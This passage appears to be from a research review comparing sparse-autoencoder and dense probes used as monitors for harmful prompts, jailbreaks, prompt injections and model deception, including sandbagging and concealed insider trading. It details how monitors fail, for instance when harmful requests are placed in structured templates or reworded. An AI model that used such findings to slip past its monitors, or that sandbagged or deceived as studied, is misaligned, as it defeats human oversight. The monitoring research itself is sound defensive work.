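Their harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They added four jailbreaks to harmful requests, including a role-play scenario and a string of odd characters found by an automated search. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful by keeping the text of a dangerous request but changing the task, for example to counting the words in it. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

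The shifted test set had 3,850 examples. Its prompts came from different collections and included innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake. It also used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating a request in capital letters.

The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A dense linear probe was almost perfect everywhere:

| | Training set | Familiar test set | Shifted test set |
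|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the dense probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss if it reads the Gemma Scope reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss if it reads the finetuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse than the dense probe and could not fit even the training set. Probes with 2 to 50 features came close to the dense probe on familiar prompts. According to the study's summary, fitting the training set takes about 20 features, but according to its results section, five already close most of the gap. These statements may reflect different standards for a good fit. On the shifted set, the sparse probes did distinctly worse than the dense probe. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite for good SAEs.

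One possible cause was the SAEs' training data, which contained no real conversations with the model, so the team finetuned the SAEs on chats. Single-feature probes improved a lot, and the best came close to the dense probe in some cases, but finetuning closed only about half the gap overall. Training new SAEs from scratch on chats gave similar results, as did adding the probe's own prompts to the finetuning data.

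The losses in the table are larger than they look, since a drop of 0.048 raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from at most 0.1% to about 5%. Finetuning reduced this loss by only a fifth, so it probably helped single-feature probes mainly by making individual features match harmful intent better, and less by preserving more information.

The study has two limitations as a comparison of sparse and dense probes. The dense probe scored 0.999, which left a sparse probe almost no room to do better. The team had also already used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which probably helped the dense probe on the shifted set.

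Dense probes do not always perform this well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested dense probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### A comparison across 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on 113 tasks, since a single task could happen to suit one method. Most of the tasks were unrelated to safety, but some covered toxic comments, hate speech and spam. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

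If researchers try many SAE probes and report whichever does best on the test set, some will score well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a rule they call the quiver of arrows. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded only that method's test AUROC. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. The difference measures how much a team would gain from having SAE probes available.

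Suppose a dense probe scores 0.90 on validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.91. Under the rule, the team picks the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.88 on the test data and the dense probe would have scored 0.89, having the SAE probe as an option has lowered the team's test score by 0.01.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried four harder conditions in which they thought SAE features might help:

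| Condition | What they varied | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | 128-feature SAE probe behind dense logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | Eight datasets with altered test prompts | SAE probe behind dense logistic regression |

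The result for scarce data is especially relevant to rare harms, where a team may have only a few dozen examples. The rule often picked SAE probes when data were very scarce, but largely because many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

The researchers compared one SAE probe directly with dense logistic regression on wrong labels and shifted inputs, because validation scores would have been misleading in those cases. The shifted datasets included translated prompts, altered names, and harder versions of grammar and logic tests. In one, the task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

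Sparse probes had one notable success with bad labels. In a grammar dataset that turned out to contain many labelling errors, a one-feature probe was more accurate than the dense probe on the mislabelled sentences. Sparse probes had no such advantage with random label errors across all the datasets.

The experiments also show a tradeoff between readability and performance. On almost every dataset, AUROC rose as the probe used more features. Probes also did better on SAEs with more active features per token, but both changes give a reviewer more to read.

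### Does pooling explain the favourable results?

Taking each feature's maximum across tokens lets an SAE probe detect harm that appears early in a long conversation, which a last-token probe can miss. Doing the same with raw activations works poorly, because a single coordinate rarely means anything and the maxima come from different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Anthropic's comparison pooled raw activations this way, which may have made its baseline too weak.

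They built a stronger dense baseline by letting the probe learn which tokens matter:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

The vector $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $q$ determines each token's attention weight $a_t$, and these weights sum to 1. The vector $v$ measures the property of interest. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe has 7,168 trainable parameters, twice as many as a linear probe without a bias term.

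On a random selection of their datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time when every probe used only the last token. Using maximum pooling for the SAE probes alone raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use attention pooling. More than half of the apparent wins therefore came from comparing a probe on the whole prompt with a probe on one token.

This helps to explain a more favourable result from OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing tested probes on GPT-4o using 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content, along with datasets of factual errors and film reviews. They ranked their SAE's roughly 512,000 features by the difference of class means after maximum pooling. Probes with about 1,000 features worked best overall.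 Given enough data, they detected harassment, violence and factual errors better than last-token probes on raw activations.

With the most training data, probes on ten features were competitive for harassment, one of the better results for a monitor that a person could read in full. However, Tillman and Mossing did not test attention pooling, so the advantage may come from reading the whole passage. Their results on film reviews support this explanation. The model seems to gather a review's sentiment in its last token, and maximum pooling made SAE probes worse on these reviews when data were scarce.

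They recommend a different method, prompted probing, for teams that can run the extra computation. The monitor appends a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and applies a dense probe to the model's activations at the end. This needed fewer labelled examples than the other probes and matched or improved on the last-token probe's performance under all four shifts tested. SAE probes did worse than the last-token probe under two of them. The comparison adjusted for differences in the probes' performance on familiar data.

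Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported the most favourable results for harmful text. They tested Gemma 2 models on toxic comments in five languages. Their preferred method sums each feature's values over all tokens and records only whether the total exceeds 1. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier catches most of the toxic comments and most of the comments it flags are toxic.

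| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| All SAE features, as on-off values | 0.85–0.90 |
| Last-token raw activations | 0.80–0.85 |
| A small set of top-ranked SAE features | 0.75–0.80 |

The small sets contained 10, 20 or 50 features, so the probes closest to a readable monitor did worst. In another comparison, averaged over transfers between languages, the small sets had a higher mean F1 than the full dictionary, and their scores varied less. The dense baseline again used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the same on-off conversion reduced the performance of their pooled probes.

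### Changes of language

Several of these studies tested probes on languages absent from the training data, with conflicting results. Bricken and colleagues' features outperformed raw activations on translated prompts. Tillman and Mossing found that SAE probes trained on English transferred to other languages worse than raw last-token probes did. Gallifant and colleagues found that training SAE classifiers on English instead of the target language lowered their F1 by 15% to 20%.

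The weak baseline may account for part of Anthropic's advantage, and the subject could matter too. A pathogen is the same thing in Korean and English, so an SAE trained mostly on biology text may well have a feature for it that fires in both languages, whereas insults depend more on idiom. No study has tested whether the subject matters by running both tasks on the same model and SAE.

### Attack prompts from unseen datasets

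Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a stricter test of transfer. He gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary text and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material such as emails. He trained each classifier on 17 of the datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every dataset.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the raw probe had an AUROC of 0.912 and a probe on all 131,072 SAE features had 0.838. But the SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 test sets (Fomin merged two of the datasets). About 5 of the 7 percentage points of difference in overall accuracy came from one large dataset that hides malicious instructions in emails, code and tables. The raw probe classified 63% of it correctly and the SAE probe 26%.

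Results differed on other models. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe averaged 76.2% accuracy, against 68.3% for the raw probe. On Llama 3.3 70B, the raw probe was slightly ahead, at 83.0% against 81.2%. Accuracy was measured at a threshold of 0.5, so a probe could do worse because its scores had drifted past the threshold, even if it still ranked prompts well. The results are still good evidence that SAE features do not always transfer worse than raw activations. But Fomin's probes used the whole dictionary, so the results are not evidence that a few features would do equally well.

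### Detecting deception

Deception is harder to detect than harmful requests because the monitor has to determine whether the model's own answer is honest. Smith and colleagues cite work in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that dense linear probes beat SAE probes at this task.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the two about equal, but neither was good. They trained probes for Gemma 2 27B on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The AUROCs for logistic regression were:

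| Kind of lie | Dense probe | Probe on all SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a question about a hazardous subject | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

A score of 0.35 is worse than guessing, since the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The activations did contain useful information. The researchers also asked the model whether its last answer had been deceptive and trained new probes on the resulting activations, using half of each test set. On the other halves, these probes scored between 0.61 and 0.92, with almost no difference between dense activations and SAE features. At least for this model, the choice between dense and sparse probes matters much less than having training examples of the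 kind of lie the probe has to detect.

### Why do sparse probes fall behind?

Smith and colleagues guess that their result has several causes. Harmful intent may be complex, and the SAE has clean features for spurious patterns but may represent the right concepts imprecisely or lack some of them.

The evidence for missing information is the most direct, because even a dense probe was less accurate on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations. Shrinkage is a less likely cause here than in Anthropic's study. Gemma Scope's training penalises the number of active features, not their size, so it puts little pressure on the SAE to make feature values too small.

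Spurious patterns are a weaker explanation for the gap between sparse and dense probes, because a dense probe can use the same patterns and the team had removed the ones it found.

Probes usually improve as they gain features, which fits the idea that harm depends on many concepts. But Smith and colleagues note that if harmful intent is a fuzzy notion that depends on who wrote the labels, it is surprising that a dense probe transfers so well. This may be because a dense probe can combine many weak cues, so it loses little when a few of them fail on new prompts, while a five-feature probe could lose a fifth of its evidence when one feature stops firing.

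But using few directions does not have to hurt transfer. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception, using principal components instead of SAE features. They had a language model describe what each of the top 100 components seemed to track and judge whether it would matter in other settings, then kept the 19 with the best ratings.

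This raised AUROC from 0.706 for the full dense probe to 0.881 on reports that concealed insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. On a third test, the dense probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

Yoo and Skapars also tried using only the components that a probe weighted most heavily on the training data, but the resulting probe transferred no better than the full dense probe. Choosing the components with the largest variance did not help on the two harder tests either. The usual ways of building a sparse probe have a similar weakness, because they also pick the features that best predict the training labels. The study covers one model and one training dataset, but it suggests that poor transfer may be due more to how the features are chosen than to how few are used.

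Dense probes can also fall short of the best possible detection. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, even a label that is a weighted sum of concepts may not be a linear function of the activations. Dense linear probes can then fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, and SAEs do not reliably recover the concepts.

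### Where do sparse probes win?

The results are easier to reconcile once we separate them by the number of features and the strength of the dense baseline.

| Study | SAE features in the probe | Dense baseline | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | No fixed limit | Same pooling as the features | About equal | SAE ahead on translations |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 | Linear probe | Nearly equal with 5 to 20 features | Dense ahead |
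| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 | Five methods, plus attention pooling | Dense ahead on average | Dense ahead |
| Tillman and Mossing | About 1,000 | Last token | SAE ahead on most tasks | SAE behind in two of four tests |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All | Last token | SAE ahead | SAE drops by 15% to 20% |
| Fomin | All | Same token as the SAE probe | Not compared | Depends on the model |
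| Moustafa and colleagues | All | Same token positions | Not compared | About equal, both poor |

Sparse probes with 128 features or fewer have no consistent advantage over a well-built dense probe, but they can work well in narrow cases. Ten features can be enough to detect a category such as harassment when labelled data are plentiful, and a single-feature probe can tolerate labelling errors when the feature closely matches the property being detected. A team monitoring for a narrow, well-defined harm might therefore lose little by using a sparse probe if it has a feature that closely matches that harm. It would lose more with a broad category such as harmful intent, especially when users find new jailbreaks.

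The comparisons rely mostly on AUROC, F1 or accuracy at a default threshold, and none measures how much harm a probe with a handful of features catches at a very low false-positive rate. Probes with similar AUROC can differ greatly at that rate, so a service may not be able to swap one probe for another even if the table lists them as "nearly equal".

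## Why do sparse monitors fail on inputs unlike their training data?

Support recovery and stability selection both describe the distribution the training prompts came from. If a spurious feature predicts the label throughout that distribution, as the question-mark feature did in Smith and colleagues' early data, the lasso tends to select it from every random half of the data. More data of the same kind only pushes the feature's selection frequency closer to 1.

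### Stable selection and valid selection

A stable (repeatable) selection of features is therefore not always valid, because the features' relationship with harm may not hold on the inputs the monitor receives in use.

A monitor's selection frequencies, cross-validated scores and error bounds depend only on its training data, so they can't show whether it will fail on the traffic it later sees. Suppose two companies train monitors on identical data, but real misuse has the same formatting quirks as the harmful training prompts only in the first company's traffic. The second company's monitor will fail, even though all of these numbers are the same for both companies.

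A spurious feature may even be more stable than a valid one. A feature for a dataset's template can fire on thousands of prompts, while a feature for a rare harm may fire on fewer than the roughly 48 that stability selection requires.

### An invented example with a formatting feature

Suppose a monitor uses two on-off features. One fires on dangerous topics and the other on formatting such as headings and bulleted lists. The monitor flags a prompt if the topic feature fires and the formatting feature does not. These invented figures give the share of training prompts on which each feature fires:

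| Feature | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 95% | 20% |
| Formatting | 5% | 60% |

If the two features fire independently within each class, recall is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the false-positive rate is 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%. The topic feature alone would give 95% recall and a 20% false-positive rate. Adding the formatting feature lowers recall by five points but removes more than half of the false alarms, so a selection rule based on prediction is likely to keep it. The formatting feature is also very stable across random samples of the data. In a random half with 1,000 prompts of each class, it would fire on about 50 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, a difference far larger than sampling noise.

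Now suppose users start pasting harmful requests into a structured template, and the formatting feature's firing rate on harmful prompts rises from 5% to 60%. Recall falls to 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%, although the topic feature alone would still catch 95% of harmful prompts. The independence assumption hardly matters, because at these rates recall must lie between 35% and 40% however the two features are related.

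The false-positive rate on harmless prompts is still 8%, so a team that tracks only false alarms would notice nothing wrong.

### Evidence from held-out datasets

Fomin's attack datasets show how easily a probe can pick up quirks of individual datasets. Eleven of his 17 test sets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. A classifier trained on SAE features identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, the raw probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both the training and test folds, but 0.912 on datasets excluded from training.

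To find the features responsible, Fomin measured how much of its weight each feature keeps when one dataset is missing from training:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is feature $j$'s weight in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out of training. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if $r_j$ was below about 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma 3 27B. On Llama, the share rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

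Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like real signals. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was missing.

Random subsampling probably wouldn't expose these features, because every random half contains all the datasets in roughly the same proportions. Leaving out a whole dataset changes the mixture, so retention can reveal these features, but not a quirk that all the datasets share.

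Shortcuts do not fully explain the drop on new datasets. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe, its pooled AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated, and he does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A ten-feature monitor would have far less redundancy than his 131,072-feature probe, so a single shortcut could affect it much more.

### When does spreading the weight help?

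How much a dense probe gains from combining many weak cues depends on whether the cues fail separately or together.

Suppose a score is the average of $k$ equally weighted cues, and a new kind of input changes each cue by a random amount with standard deviation $\tau$. If the changes in any two cues have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the change in the score is

$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

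| Number of cues | Independent changes ($\rho = 0$) | Correlated changes ($\rho = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.32\,\tau$ | $0.74\,\tau$ |
| 100 | $0.10\,\tau$ | $0.71\,\tau$ |

Going from 10 cues to 100 cuts the disturbance by more than two thirds if the cues change independently, but makes almost no difference if their changes have a correlation of 0.5. For example, if fifty coordinates in a dense probe all respond to formatting, a new template moves all fifty at once, so they in effect act as a single shortcut. Extra coordinates can also add shortcuts that a shorter list would have left out.

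A few features can cause most of a probe's errors, even when the probe uses hundreds. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* tested two harmful-prompt probes, with 415 and 862 non-zero weights, on prompts with added context, new formatting or small edits. Their AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every change, but 4.2% to 9.5% of their decisions flipped. For each prompt and type of change, the paper identified the features that had shifted most consistently, typically about 20. Restoring these features to their original values reversed about 72% of the errors.

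In all 27 SAEs tested in the same study, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper disturbed features more than changing words or punctuation did. The invented formatting example therefore illustrates a realistic kind of failure, although the measured losses were much smaller than those in the example.

### Reliance on wording

A probe may learn which words appear in harmful training prompts instead of what the prompts ask for. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) removed highly predictive words from test prompts and found that the AUROC of linear probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. Random ranking would score about 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the probes nearly always ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one. The test is harsh because removing a word such as "bomb" may also remove what made the request harmful.

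*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing probes on intact prompts from other datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, depending on the language model and training set.

The lowest figures came from probes trained to separate the ForbiddenQuestions dataset from Alpaca's harmless instructions. One likely reason is that these probes had partly learned to tell questions from instructions. Many of the unfamiliar harmful prompts are instructions, which such a probe would treat as harmless.

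The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but keep the grammar. For example, a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these versions. When GPT-4o also paraphrased them to change their style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This pattern is hard to explain if the probes were responding mainly to harm, although the swaps sometimes produced odd phrases and the paraphrases may have resembled the harmless training data in other ways.

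Wang and colleagues also found that a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. This doesn't prove that the two rely on the same cues, since a probe could score well on an easy dataset using either wording or meaning.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared probes with text-only classifiers on a harder dataset, XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as asking how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. On types of prompt missing from their training data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier had 0.73. On prompts from a separate benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. Activations can therefore carry information about harm beyond the wording, but for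 three of the four models, the probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench.

All these probes were dense. A sparse probe could have the same weakness, because selecting features by predictive power would favour one that fires on the telltale words.

### Information that a linear rule misses

A probe can fail even when the model has the information the probe needs. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on the two datasets where the probes failed.

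David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used this ability to improve dense probes. They added text telling the model to classify the user's message, a form of Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing. On unseen datasets, this raised average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, whose probe already scored near the maximum. Asking the model to use the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

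Their explanation for Gemma is that each dataset's malicious prompts originally lay along a somewhat different direction, and the request to classify aligned these directions. In a separate test of transfer to an unseen source, Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

There may also be a geometric limit when a model represents more concepts than its activations have coordinates. Suppose activations have two coordinates and each prompt contains one concept, at a strength between 1 and 2. Weapons point along (1, 0), with fireworks 30 degrees to one side and mining 30 degrees to the other:

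| Concept | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | (0.87, 0.5) | (1.73, 1) |
| Weapons | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Mining | (0.87, −0.5) | (1.73, −1) |

The weak weapons prompt at (1, 0) is a weighted average of the four harmless prompts in the table. Its score on any linear probe is the same weighted average of their scores, so at least one harmless prompt must score at least as high. This is true even though the direction of the activations always identifies the concept.

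The problem can stay hidden during training. If the training data include weapons and fireworks but not mining, a linear probe can separate the two perfectly by pointing away from fireworks. Mining lies on the side opposite fireworks, so the probe will score it even higher than weapons of the same strength.

A single JumpReLU feature doesn't solve this, because it switches on when a linear score passes a threshold. Several features together could solve it if the SAE had learned the right directions.

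*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested this possibility on synthetic data by training on some combinations of concepts and testing on others. With 100 concepts and at least 1,000 training examples, a linear probe was 68% accurate on the new combinations, and probes on SAE features did worse. A slower method, which learned its own dictionary and solved a lasso problem for each input to find which concepts were present, reached 88%.

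The gap remained when that slower procedure was used with the SAE's dictionary, so the main fault lay in the directions the SAE had learned. The slower procedure also learned directions poorly when there were thousands of concepts. It is still unclear how often real harm probes fail for this reason, since wording and dataset quirks could produce similar failures.

### Features that switch off in combination

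A feature relevant to harm can fail to fire when its concept appears alongside others. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features active on a noun in a short sentence with those active on the same noun after adding adjectives, such as changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel". The additions typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's original features, and more adjectives switched off more of them.

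If a monitor's features behaved this way, requiring several to fire at once would be risky. Suppose it needs three features, and each has an independent 20% chance of switching off. All three would stay on only 51% of the time. If each had a 60% chance of switching off, all three would stay on only 6% of the time.

Feature absorption may contribute but is probably not the main cause, because Bolik and colleagues saw similar losses in SAEs designed to reduce it. They also checked each feature's value before the SAE applied its threshold. In the small Gemma model they examined most closely, about 80% of the lost features that had been active at earlier layers had values near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative values.

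A small drop in a feature's value can remove its whole contribution to a sparse probe if the value falls below the activation threshold, while a dense probe's score changes only slightly. In a TopK SAE, which limits how many features can be active at once, each new feature also displaces an old one.

The experiment used 200 nouns with everyday adjectives and counted all active features, including many that no harm probe would select. It shows that adding context can switch features off, but not how often this would make a safety monitor miss a harmful request.

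### Thresholds that no longer fit

A fixed threshold can miss most harmful inputs when a probe's scores shift on new data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts across four models, with two at 22%. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread on both datasets, a fall from 90% to 22% means the toxic OR-Bench prompts scored on average about two standard deviations lower than the unsafe XSTest prompts.

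Resetting the threshold would recover some of this recall but also cause more false alarms, because the rankings had also worsened. A team also needs labelled examples of the new harmful inputs to measure the lost recall, and may not have any when a new jailbreak first appears.

Some shifts hurt performance much less. Wiryadi (2026) translated test sets for high-stakes conversations into Indonesian, a language absent from the probes' training data. Average AUROC fell by about 1%, from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. AUROC fell by 6% to 13% when the same probes, trained on synthetic data, were tested on more natural conversations. Good results on translated test sets are therefore weak evidence that a monitor will work on real traffic.

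### A study of answerable questions

Many of the studies above used only dense probes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared dense probes with individual SAE features on several kinds of shift. The task was to detect whether a question is answerable. Depending on the setting, a question may be unanswerable because a passage lacks the relevant fact, an equation contains an unknown variable, or the model does not know the person in question.

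They selected features and trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, using Gemma 2 and dictionaries of about 131,000 features. The best single features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, and dense probes about 90%. On the other datasets, the results at layer 31 were mixed:

| Test data | Best SAE features | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|
| Similar passages and questions | A few matched the dense probe | Fairly good |
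| Equations | Several did well | Did well |
| Questions about celebrities | A few did fairly well | Did poorly |
| Yes/no questions | Did poorly | Varied |

The dense probes had strong results on SQuAD, but their accuracy on unfamiliar data varied widely. Probes trained with different seeds pointed in very similar directions and still failed on the celebrity questions, so dense probes can also be stable without being valid.

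Combining several SAE features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature. At least for the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, the dictionary at layer 20 contained good features, but the search on SQuAD did not find them.

### Can a few directions transfer well?

Yoo and Skapars found the same problem with their deception probes. The activations contained a small set of directions that transferred well, but ordinary training on the 231 role-played answers did not find it.

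Yoo and Skapars searched the top 100 principal components to find out how well a probe trained only on role-play could transfer. They started with no components. At each step, they tried adding each remaining component, retrained the probe on role-play, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. They stopped when no component added more than 0.001, then tested the resulting probe on target examples that the search had not used.

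The search chose an average of 15 components for reports that concealed insider trading, 14 for sandbagging, and 8 for false denials of insider trading. On the two harder tests, the resulting probes came close to probes trained directly on the target data:

| Probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full dense probe trained on role-play | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe on components chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
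| Role-play probe on components chosen by the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A team facing a new kind of deception has no labelled examples of it, so it couldn't run this search. The role-play probe's own weights are no substitute for the search.

Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the target data wasn't reliable either. It worked well for insider trading reports but did worse than chance on sandbagging. This may be because a component can separate honest from deceptive answers in both the role-play data and the target data but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on role-play would give it the wrong sign.

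The judge in the table is GPT-5 mini, the language model that described and rated the components without seeing any target data. It described each component from the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, and was instructed to give surface cues low ratings. On a scale of 1 to 10, no component scored above 6, and the 19 that Yoo and Skapars kept scored 6 in both runs. On insider trading reports, using these 19 closed 78% of the gap between the full dense probe and the search, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%.

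One component that the judge rated highly contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. The judge gave another component a score of only 3 because it seemed to separate talk of medical leave from talk of project status, yet the search had chosen it for two of the three targets. Descriptions can therefore help identify components that transfer, but they can also lead a team to discard useful ones.

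Each of these components is a dense direction that combines all 4,096 activation coordinates, so a probe on 15 of them is low-dimensional but not sparse. SAE features might behave differently.

The best components also differed between targets. The search selected only five for more than one target, and none for all three. A set of features that works for one kind of shift may therefore be a poor choice for another.

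## Does being able to read the features make a monitor more reliable?

If a monitor relies on a shortcut that is present throughout its training data, tests on data from the same source can't reveal the problem, but a person reading the list of features might notice it at once. A team could then remove the feature or fix the data. So far, researchers have had more success finding flaws this way than repairing monitors by deleting features.

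### Two shortcuts that researchers found by reading

Smith and colleagues found their question-mark feature by inspecting the features whose average values differed most between HarmBench's harmful requests and Alpaca's harmless ones. They then checked the prompts and saw that the harmful ones were all instructions rather than questions. They also used SAE features to find other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They standardised the formatting before their main experiments. They doubt that they would have noticed the question marks from dense probes alone.

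Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw in their machine-written prompts about biology. One feature fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headings. It often had a large negative weight, so it pushed the classifier toward labeling a prompt harmless. In three of the datasets, the feature fired on 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless.

When they set this feature to zero and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on several machine-written test sets and barely changed on the human-written one. The scores probably fell because those test sets contained the same shortcut, which the classifier no longer used. A team that judged the repair by its test scores would have restored the feature.

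Both flaws were shortcuts in the data that can cause errors in dense and sparse classifiers alike, so fixing them helps any classifier trained on that data.

A team can therefore benefit from reading features without running a sparse monitor, or even having an SAE for the model it wants to monitor. Smith and colleagues suggest using a model that already has SAEs, such as Gemma 2, to look for flaws in a dataset before training a probe on a larger model.

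### Can a team find the same flaws without an SAE?

Kantamneni and colleagues found a shortcut in a dataset of human-written and AI-written text. A single feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but seemed to fire mainly on punctuation. The AI-written passages ended more often in a full stop, and the human-written ones in a space.

They then looked for the same flaw without the SAE by running an ordinary dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The highest-scoring tokens were also punctuation. The dense probe also matched the SAE on the grammar dataset with labelling errors, where both identified ungrammatical sentences labelled as grammatical. A vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels.

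Even so, Kantamneni and Engels argue in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that finding such flaws is among the best uses of SAEs. Finding them took much less effort with features, because public tools already provided descriptions. They also expect the dense method to miss a shortcut if it is only the second or third most important cue. In Smith and colleagues' data, for instance, question marks might have dominated the top-scoring text and hidden the brackets.

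*UNMASK* (2026) points out that a classifier may use only some of the spurious patterns in its training data. A sparse monitor also makes it easier to check which ones it uses, because a reviewer can see from the weights which features affect the score. To check a dense probe, the team has to test prompts that differ only in the suspected pattern.

### Does removing bad features repair a monitor?

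Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, the best-known repair method, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They used it on a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Gender and profession were correlated in the training data, so the classifier could rely on either. A person read the features that most affected its predictions and removed those unrelated to profession, such as features that fired on "he" or on female names. The researchers couldn't readily do the same with individual neurons, which they couldn't interpret.

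*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns SHIFT into a score for SAEs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Each $A$ is a classifier's accuracy on biographies where gender no longer predicts profession. A score of 0 means removing features didn't help, and 1 means the repaired classifier matches the ideal one. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly repaired a lasso classifier on SAE features by removing the gender features by hand. They matched the accuracy of earlier methods much more efficiently.

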